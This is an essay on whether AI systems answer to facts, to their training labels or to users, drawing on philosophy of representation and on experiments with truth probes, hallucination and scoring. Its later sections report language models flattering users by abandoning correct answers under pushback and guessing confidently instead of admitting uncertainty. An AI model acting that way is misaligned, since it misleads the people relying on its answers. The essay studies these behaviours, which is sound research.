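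If training gives these systems functions, the standard each has of its own depends on what its training compared the outputs with.

| System | What training compares its output with | An error by that standard | What the standard doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird classifier | Labels that people gave the photographs | "Shag" for a bird whose label is "cormorant" | Mistakes that the labellers always make |
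| MuZero | The score or result of the game | Predicting points for a move that earns none | Details that don't affect play |
| AlphaFold 2 | Structures that laboratories measured | Placing a loop far from its measured position | Shapes a protein takes only outside the laboratory |

Of the three standards, the classifier's comes closest to answering to speakers. If the labellers always called shags cormorants, training would favour repeating their mistake, just as it favours agreeing with raters who share a misconception. So a system without language can still have a standard that depends on what people say.

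Brandom would compare the classifier with the parrot. The classifier's probabilities add up to one, so a higher probability for "cormorant" means a lower one for "shag", but this does not show that the classifier, unlike the parrot, captures the fact that the first rules out the second. If "bird" were also on the list, a higher probability for "cormorant" would leave less for "bird" too, although every cormorant is a bird.

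Burge would ask whether the classifier has constancies. It may output "cormorant" for near and distant birds in any light, but it can do this without representing a particular bird as having a certain size or shape. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that standard classifiers relied heavily on surface texture, and output "elephant" for a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. The philosopher William Ramsey gives a reason to doubt that states like the classifier's represent anything. As Tonneau explains in *Metaphor and Truth* (2011), Ramsey thinks that many states that scientists call representations are more like receptors, and that only structured representations deserve the name.

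MuZero's model is a better candidate, because the program uses it in place of the game to plan moves, much as a walker plans a route on a map. Its errors don't depend on anyone's opinion, since a move either earns points or doesn't. But training never requires the model to reproduce the screen. If it leaves out the scenery, or treats two positions alike because they are equally good, it has made no mistake by the standard it was trained on.

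During training, a difference between the predicted and actual reward changes MuZero's weights. After training, MuZero plans again from the new position. Neither process needs a state that represents the earlier prediction as false, but Davidson's notion of surprise requires one. Davidson discussed an imaginary creature, raised alone, that fails to hammer a piece of metal flat, sits still for a quarter of an hour and then builds a hotter fire. He granted that if the creature was surprised, it had beliefs. A program that stopped relying on its model after a failed prediction, and tried out moves to find the fault, would be more like this creature than MuZero is.

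AlphaFold 2's main input is a sequence of letters, so it doesn't perceive proteins, and Burge's account of perception doesn't apply to it directly. Evans's explanation of error is easier to extend. The sequence determines which protein the prediction is about, and the predicted positions represent that protein as having a shape it may not have. Like a map, the prediction can be accurate to different degrees.

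Unlike the frog, AlphaFold 2 gives each part of its prediction a confidence score, which estimates how closely that part will match an experiment. It can therefore be wrong about its own accuracy as well as about the protein. But when a score is low, biologists have to run an experiment or look for the source of the problem, because AlphaFold 2 does neither.

The measured structures can also be misleading. Most of those used in training came from proteins packed into crystals, and the packing can bend part of a protein. If it always bent a certain kind of loop, training would reward predicting the bend even if the loop has a different shape in a living cell, just as it rewarded agreement with the jammed sensor.

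### Tracking the world and having a role in language

The philosopher Huw Price distinguishes two notions of representation in a way that lets one accept something from both sides. In lectures he published with Blackburn and colleagues in 2013, e-representation means that a state correlates with some feature of its environment, as a fuel gauge's needle does with the petrol in the tank. I-representation means that a state has a position in an inferential or functional network. Price advised philosophers to recognise both notions without combining them in one account or treating one as more important.

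AlphaFold 2's predictions correlate with the shapes of proteins, but the model doesn't draw conclusions from them. For example, it may place a loop across a pocket in a protein's surface, but it doesn't infer that a drug won't fit into the pocket. The predicted positions do have a functional role in its computations, so it has e-representation without i-representation only if we limit i-representation to roles in reasoning, as Brandom would.

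A text-only chatbot can infer "The drug won't fit" from "The loop covers the pocket". But its sentences correlate with the world only through what people write, so it mainly has i-representation, which depends on a sentence's role in inference.

Kriegel (2013), in *Two Notions of Mental Representation*, distinguishes objective from subjective representation and argues that tracking theories are incomplete because tracking alone doesn't explain the subjective kind. On this view, AlphaFold 2 might represent a protein's shape objectively even if nothing appears to it in any way.

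Leighton applies Price's distinction to chatbots and divides e-representation further. A thermometer tracks the temperature automatically, whereas a map of Pittsburgh doesn't show a new street until somebody revises it. Leighton holds that maps and sentences misrepresent when people lose their entitlement to rely on them, because the practice of challenging and correcting them has turned up a reason not to. This account, like others that tie error to what people find out, has trouble with mistakes that nobody discovers. AlphaFold's developers have released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and laboratories have measured the structures of only a small fraction of those proteins. A prediction that misplaces a loop is still inaccurate even if nobody ever measures the protein.

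### What concepts add

If a laboratory measures a protein and finds a loop far from where AlphaFold 2 placed it, the prediction was inaccurate, whether or not AlphaFold 2 has concepts. If training gave AlphaFold 2 the function of matching the shapes of proteins, the prediction also failed by the system's own standard. Brandom, Davidson and McDowell are more convincing if we read them as describing a further ability that lets a thinker do something about her mistakes.

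A biologist may conclude from AlphaFold 2's prediction that a certain drug would bind to a protein. If a measured structure then shows a loop with a different shape from the one predicted, she has reason to withdraw that claim, change her plans and look again at related proteins. But she can also question the measurement, because the crystal may have bent the loop. Her concepts let her distinguish the protein from the measurement. AlphaFold 2 can't question the measurement. During training, any difference between a prediction and a measured structure counts against the prediction. Similarly, a birdwatcher can dispute the label on a photograph, whereas training can only adjust a classifier to match it.

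This ability affects what a system can answer to. A bird classifier or protein predictor can track the world as well as its labels or measurements allow, but it can't discover a systematic fault in them. Someone who knows that the labels are supposed to be about birds, or the measurements about proteins, can look for such faults and correct them.

Concepts also allow claims that are simply true or false. A predicted structure can be slightly inaccurate, but "The loop covers the pocket" is false if the loop does not reach across it. A set of atomic positions for one protein also cannot express the claim that no protein in its family binds the drug.

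A chatbot can use AlphaFold 2 as a tool and put the results into words. The combined system has both tracking and a role in reasoning, but it still has to connect them properly. If AlphaFold 2 gives the loop a low confidence score and the chatbot leaves this out, "The loop covers the pocket" will sound more certain than the prediction warrants, and a biologist may reject a good drug.

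## What experiments show about truth, repetition and approval

Suppose a lorry driver asks a language model for the weight limit on a bridge. Engineers have just lowered the limit to 3 tonnes, and the model has their notice. Most of its training text about the bridge gives the old limit of 18 tonnes, and the driver says he thinks it is 7.5. If the model outputs one of these figures, we can tell whether it followed the notice, most of its training text or the user. A yes-or-no question, such as whether the bridge is open, would tell us less, because at least two of the three sources would have to give the same answer.

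One answer could be a fluke, so a good experiment changes each source separately. If the answer changes to 5 when a new notice gives a limit of 5 tonnes, but stays the same when the driver's opinion changes, then the answer depends on the notice. The model also has to receive some information about the new limit, because otherwise an answer of 18 would show only that the model was out of date.

Such experiments measure what a model's answers track, but they can't show on their own which norm applies to the model. If a pupil copies every answer from the girl beside her, her answers track that girl's, but the teacher is still right to mark them on whether the sums are correct. Experiments can still help to show what training favoured, and so which functions a model's states might have.

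### Random mistakes and consistent ones

Text on the internet often gives several answers to the same question, yet language models tend to output the true one. Repetition explains some of this, because true answers are often more common than false ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, removed this advantage by training small networks on text in which true and false answers were equally common.

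The main collection contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version, the mistakes were random. For 3(2x + 5) − 4x, the correct solution ends in 2x + 15, and a solution with a random mistake might end in 2x + 11. In the other version, the mistakes in each type of problem all came from one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, which gives 2x + 5 for the same problem.

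A common way to test such a network is to give it the correct solution and one false solution, and record how often it assigns the correct one a higher probability. With a single false rule, it did so in 47 per cent of comparisons, close to chance. Krestnikov then trained networks on text with several competing false rules, chosen at random for each problem. With ten rules, the figure was 90 per cent. In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov presented this result as the main evidence that networks favour truth when falsehoods don't form one compact system, but withdrew that claim in the current version.

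The comparison is unfair when there are many false answers. Suppose a network gives half its probability to the correct answer and divides the other half equally among ten false ones. The correct answer then beats each false answer by 50 per cent to 5, although the network has given truth no more probability than falsehood. Krestnikov's fairer measure adds up the probabilities of all the false answers that the program generating the mistakes could have produced:

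share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(false₁) + P(false₂) + …)

A network that only reproduced the frequencies in the text would score 50 per cent, however many false answers there were. These results are for networks with 3.5 million weights.

| Competing false rules | Paired comparisons the correct answer wins | Correct answer's share against all false answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0% | 47.9% |
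| 2 | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 83.1% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 86.1% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 90.1% | 38.7% |

The share doesn't rise as the number of rules grows. It falls, but the fall is harder to interpret because small networks also give some probability to answers that never occurred in the text, and the measure counts more of these as the list of false answers gets longer.

By the fairer measure, the networks still preferred correct solutions to random mistakes, but less strongly. Networks with 86 million weights gave the correct solution a share of 59.0 per cent on the first collection of problems and 59.4 per cent on a second, whereas paired comparisons on the first had suggested 87.4 per cent. Against a single false rule, the correct solution's share stayed between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent at every size from 3.5 to 86 million weights. This slight disadvantage arose mostly because the false solutions were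 shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. When the solutions were equally long, the correct and false ones received nearly equal shares.

Repetition had a much larger effect. The false rule won 72 per cent of paired comparisons when it supplied 60 per cent of the solutions, and 90 per cent when it supplied 80 per cent. Krestnikov also altered paragraphs from Wikipedia, always replacing "France" with "Japan" and "Paris" with "Tokyo". The networks again showed no preference for the true versions.

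Consistent falsehood can compete with truth because pretraining penalises only poor predictions. A network that has learned both the true rule and the false one can compute both answers to a problem. Nothing in the text marks one answer as false, and the two occur equally often, so neither is the better prediction. Random mistakes follow no rule, so the network has to memorise each one or spread its probability over many possibilities.

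Krestnikov's results do not support the idea that truth has an advantage because it takes less memory to store. The tests used false rules that relied on a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. If memory were the explanation, truth should have done better against the longer tables, but at 86 million weights its share was 55.6, 51.9, 52.6 and 51.3 per cent, respectively. The first figure is also an exception to the main result, since truth had an advantage there over a single simple rule, and Krestnikov has no full explanation for it.

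How predictable the mistakes are seems to matter more. In networks with between 418 million and 3.08 billion weights, truth's share was between 54 and 57 per cent against random mistakes and about 50 per cent against one false rule. When a single digit in the problem determined which false answer the text gave, truth's share fell to between 43 and 45 per cent. Even then, the networks still gave the correct answer more probability than the particular false answer in the text, and the low share may partly reflect networks that were worse at arithmetic.

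Truth gained nine percentage points without any help from repetition, which could be cited as evidence that pretraining favours the world. But it gained them only when the mistakes were disorderly, so it would have gained nothing against a community that made the same mistake everywhere. A network that predicted the text perfectly would also have given truth exactly half, so the extra nine points are a small error by the standard of pretraining.

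Mathematical truths are orderly, so it is hard to tell whether a network favours them because they are true or because they are orderly. Birthdays would be a better test, because no rule connects people's names with the days they were born. The training text could give two birthdays for each person, the real one and a false one calculated from the letters of their name, each stated once. If the network favoured the real dates for those people, order could not explain it. Krestnikov's results suggest that it would favour the false dates at least as much.

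### Directions for truth inside a model

A model could represent the facts internally and still output something else, as a flatterer does, so researchers also examine its internal activity. While a network processes a statement, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space of many dimensions. They enter many true and false statements and look for a direction that separates the two groups of points. The simplest method of finding one subtracts the average of the false points from the average of the true ones. A probe is a formula that uses a new statement's position along this direction to classify it as true or false.

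In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) examined how earlier sentences affect such probes. They used Llama 2 and OLMo, openly available models with 7 or 13 billion weights. The sentence "The children are wet", for example, should become more probable after "Four children are playing in some water". On school science questions, one probe of the smaller Llama 2 model gave answers an average probability of 0.50 when no other sentences came before them. The average rose to 0.78 after sentences that supported the answer and fell to 0.24 after sentences that contradicted it.

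Rows of random characters moved the same probe about as far, on average, as the relevant sentences did, so the movement is weak evidence of good reasoning. Fitting the probe to statements that came after relevant sentences roughly halved this problem. The probe's direction also affects later processing. When Schouten and colleagues shifted the activity for an earlier sentence backwards along it, the probability of statements that followed from that sentence fell by up to about ten percentage points.

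More recent work also finds that context changes these directions. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), adding text generally moved true and false statements further apart, and relevant text usually had more effect than random text. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports a larger change. Information that a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation may be represented as non-factual by the end, or the reverse, although general knowledge mostly stays the same. The paper suggests that the model may be playing a role the conversation calls for.

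Sensitivity to context isn't a fault in itself. After reading a closure notice, a model that tracked the state of the bridge would move "The bridge is open" towards the false side, as it should. But the direction might instead track what someone in the conversation would say, or what most people believe. Schouten and colleagues accept that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are hard to separate from common ones. They also found signs that instruction training made OLMo more likely to represent an earlier assertion as true, even when the assertion conflicted with the model's own estimate.

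Popular misconceptions would help separate these possibilities. Many people repeat that a goldfish remembers things for only three seconds, while fewer texts report experiments showing otherwise. A direction for truth should group the popular claim with the falsehoods. Researchers could also ask a model to play someone who believes that the Earth is flat. If one direction reversed for "The Earth is flat" and another stayed the same, the second would be a better candidate for what the model takes to be true, much as an actor keeps her own beliefs while speaking her lines.

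Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that most probes can only classify a statement as true or false. They tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion weights on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Some statements used invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A model can't have learned whether these statements are true, but probes built to separate true from false often classified them confidently as one or the other. These probes also transferred poorly from one subject to another.

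Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe that uses every token of a statement to classify it as true, false or neither, and they found a distinct signal for each class. On one measure, the directions for truth and falsehood spanned 1.93 dimensions, whereas opposite ends of a single line would span one. Shifting a model's activity along the truth direction also changed the probability of the correct completion more than the probability of a random completion.

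Researchers who train probes to tell a model's representations of true statements from those of false ones label the statements using maps and databases, so the labels record what people know. A map shows that "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but the model may never have encountered Bissau. Any probe that reproduces such labels may therefore reveal more about the researchers' knowledge than about the model's.

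The third signal might mean that a model distinguishes falsehood from lack of evidence, as anything that tracked the facts would need to. Or the signal might respond only to unfamiliar words such as Staakess, which nobody writes about. One could test this with the statement that there were exactly 412 bridge crossings in 1931, which uses only familiar words but has no evidence behind it because nobody counted the crossings. One could also test fictional places such as Gotham City. People have written a great deal about it, so a signal that depended on the amount of text might treat it like a real town.

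### Why guessing pays

A model can output falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The training text probably didn't often give any of these dates as his birthday, and nobody in the conversation had suggested them.

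Their explanation compares producing true statements with recognising them. One can use a language model to sort statements by counting as true every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. If nothing in the training text distinguishes a person's real birthday from the other dates, the model will sort many of these statements wrongly. Kalai and colleagues prove that it must then also produce false ones:

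rate of false outputs ≥ 2 × rate of sorting errors − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of false ones. For birthdays, V/E is tiny because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it rates as likely and their total frequency in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, a simple rescaling of the probabilities would reduce the penalty.

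The argument also implies a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should give a false date at least 20 per cent of the time. This relies on Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. For example, if a fifth of the butterflies in a naturalist's net are the only specimens of their species, the chance that her next butterfly will belong to a new species is about a fifth.

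OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, points out that models can still avoid false answers by declining to answer when they are uncertain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

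They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold *t*, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. If *t* is 0.9, the penalty is nine points. An answer with probability *p* of being right then scores *p* − 9(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.9. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a later version of the work in *Nature*, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

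A result for a more recent model fits this account, although the figures are second-hand. According to the website Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, correctly answered 57 per cent of questions on the AA-Omniscience knowledge test, the highest share so far, but was confidently wrong nearly nine times in ten when a question went beyond what it knew. If that means nearly nine in ten of the questions it didn't get right, it gave about 37 wrong answers per 100 questions and declined to answer six. With one point added for each correct answer and one deducted for each wrong one, it would score about 20, while a model that answered only 50 questions, all correctly, would score 50.

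Whether a model should answer also depends on its calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days when she puts the chance of rain at 70 per cent. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI's results, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce.

The δ in the proof compares a pretrained model with its training text. On most exam questions the text is right, so good calibration on them doesn't show whether the model's confidence follows the text or the facts. The two kinds of calibration would differ on questions where, say, 80 per cent of documents repeat the same mistake. A model calibrated to the text would give that mistake a probability of about 0.8, and would be wrong about nearly all such questions.

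Test scores depend less on speakers, provided that the answer key is accurate. A correct guess at someone's birthday earns a point because the person was born on that day, whatever the examiner believed beforehand. However, the usual scoring does not reward a model for distinguishing a guess from a well-supported answer. Researchers could check for this ability by raising *t* in steps. A model whose refusals depend on its chance of being right will drop its least reliable answers first, while one that has only learned to sound cautious will drop good and bad answers alike.

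### Agreeing with the user

Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with users against the facts. The usual test is to challenge a model after it gives a correct answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which asking only "are you sure?" changed 46 per cent of answers, averaged over ten models and seven classification tasks. The question contains no evidence about the subject, so the facts can't easily explain why so many answers changed.

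Models differ a great deal, however. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measured three small open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. A wrong opinion from the user changed the answer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 32.8 per cent of the usable questions, and an objection with no content changed it on 38.6 per cent. The same kind of objection changed 10.7 per cent of answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.8 per cent from Gemma-2-9B. These rates don't carry over to the leading systems, which are much larger and newer.

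A change of answer may also be sensible. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.6 and the only alternative 0.4, and the user prefers the alternative. If users are right in 80 per cent of such disagreements, whichever answer is true, Bayes' theorem reduces the probability of the model's answer to

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.27,

so it ought to change its answer. If it had started at 0.99, the result would be about 0.96, and it ought to keep it. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) therefore studies how often models conform at different levels of uncertainty. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reserves "sycophancy" in the strict sense for agreeing with a claim that the model knows to be false. To apply this definition, its authors keep only facts for which a model accepts the true statement and rejects the false one.

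*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tests models on questions based on real internet searches and allows the answers "Yes", "No" and "Uncertain". A model that switches from the right answer to the user's wrong one has adopted the user's belief, while one that switches to "Uncertain" has given up a truth without agreeing with anyone. The usual test can't record a switch to "Uncertain".

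When a model gets a question wrong only because a user made a false claim, it may be responding as it would to any new claim in its input, rather than to the prospect of the user's approval. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) examines this in four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. It takes multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly, adds a statement supporting a wrong option, and varies who makes the statement and how reliable they seem. In a second condition, the user and an outside source support different wrong options. A third varies who will see the answer.

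If a false claim has the same effect on a model whether it comes from the user or from a reference book, a tendency to please the user can't fully explain that effect. The model may be treating what it is told as evidence, in which case reliable sources should influence it more than unreliable ones. If its answers change depending on who will read them, that would suggest it is seeking approval instead, because the reader's identity is not evidence about the subject. A model might do both, or it might repeat whatever claim it read last, which would be neither.

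Training on human feedback is an obvious possible cause of this tendency, since raters may prefer answers that agree with them. But people often give way in conversation, so a network could also learn to do this from ordinary text. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy at successive stages of training, including before any feedback. It distinguishes changes from a right answer to a wrong one (regressive) from changes in the other direction (progressive). If regressive changes were already common after pretraining, imitation of speakers would explain them. A sharp rise after human feedback would be evidence that approval had shaped them.

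Small differences in method can affect all these results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites work showing that models score quite differently when the user's input is a question instead of an assertion. It also notes that researchers often use another language model to judge sycophancy without checking its judgements against people's. So a single rate, such as the 46 per cent, measures how a model responds to one form of pressure, not how well it keeps to the facts in general.

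### Stability as a sign of truth

In *Against All Likelihood* (2026), the machine learning researcher David Lopez-Paz argues that we should judge a statement by whether it stays the same across relevant changes of setting, not by the probability a model assigns it. Improbable things happen every day, and often-repeated statements can be false. A well-trained model would output "The capital of France is Berlin" if its training text repeated the sentence often enough. A person who heard this claim from one large source would reject it if teachers, encyclopedias and friends all contradicted it. Lopez-Paz takes the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who defined objective facts as those that don't change under any admissible transformation, such as a change of observer.

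He illustrates it with three quantities. One can think of X₁ as the load on a girder, Y as how far the girder bends, and X₂ as the reading of a gauge. Y equals X₁ plus random variation of size *e*, which differs between settings, and X₂ equals Y plus random variation of size 1. The best prediction of Y from X₁ alone is always X₁. The best prediction from both is

X₁/(*e*² + 1) + *e*²X₂/(*e*² + 1),

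which changes with the setting. Where *e* is 3, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, and this formula has an average squared error of 0.9, against 9 for X₁ alone. But if someone takes the same weights to a setting where *e* is 0.1, the error is about 0.81, while X₁ alone has an error of only 0.01. The formula that fits the training data best therefore does much worse elsewhere than the one based on what causes the girder to bend.

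Lopez-Paz and colleagues built this idea into a training method in 2019, but he reports limited evidence that it had any advantage over ordinary training. He now outlines a procedure in which a language model answering a question would list perspectives that might affect the answer, respond from each one, and then extract what the responses have in common. For a set of symptoms, the perspectives might be those of three medical specialists. If the responses had nothing in common, the model should decline to answer. He reports no experiments with this procedure.

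It might remove errors caused by the wording of a question or by tailoring answers to please a particular user, since a user's opinion would affect only some of the answers. But it would not remove a mistake repeated throughout the training text. If every document has "Tokyo" where it should have "Paris", the model will answer "Tokyo" whether it is playing a physician, a historian or a poet. Lopez-Paz accepts this, and says that such errors call for other models, retrieval of new information, or experiments on the world.

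A community can also produce stability across settings by itself, through schoolbooks and encyclopedias that copy one another. Stability is better evidence about the world when the sources examined the subject independently, as several laboratories did when they tried to repeat the cold fusion experiment. Lopez-Paz also leaves open which changes of setting are relevant, and thinks we can discover this only as inquiry proceeds. For example, a bridge's weight limit can change overnight, so an answer that stays the same the next day could be wrong as a result.

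### Looking at the thing itself

A spelling question allows a small experiment because the prompt contains the word itself. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, went through the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Part of V3's difficulty is that it receives the word as tokens such as "EEP".

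R1's answer seems to depend on the word itself, but R1 might only be imitating the many examples in children's books and on websites of people spelling words aloud. Testing R1 on strings of letters that nobody has written before would distinguish these explanations. If changing one letter to a D regularly raises the answer by one, the answer depends on the string, even if R1 learned the method from people.

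Tests with pictures extend this to things outside the conversation. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* describes the PENDULUM tests, in which a model answers a question about a picture and a user then contradicts what the picture shows. A model that keeps its answer has relied on the picture over the user. This doesn't show whether it would also rely on the picture over what people most often write, since most pictures show what people would expect. A photograph of a green fire engine would test that, because people nearly always describe fire engines as red.

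A search tool makes the interpretation harder, because its results reach the model as more text. When the lorry driver's model outputs 3 tonnes after a search finds the engineers' notice, it may be tracking the limit, or it may be repeating the latest figure in its input. Researchers can tell these apart by changing the order. If the driver gives his opinion after the search and the answer becomes 7.5, the model gave the notice no special weight. If the answer stays at 3, they can add a photograph of a newer sign showing a limit of 5 tonnes. A model that tracked the limit would then answer 5, despite both the notice and the driver's opinion.
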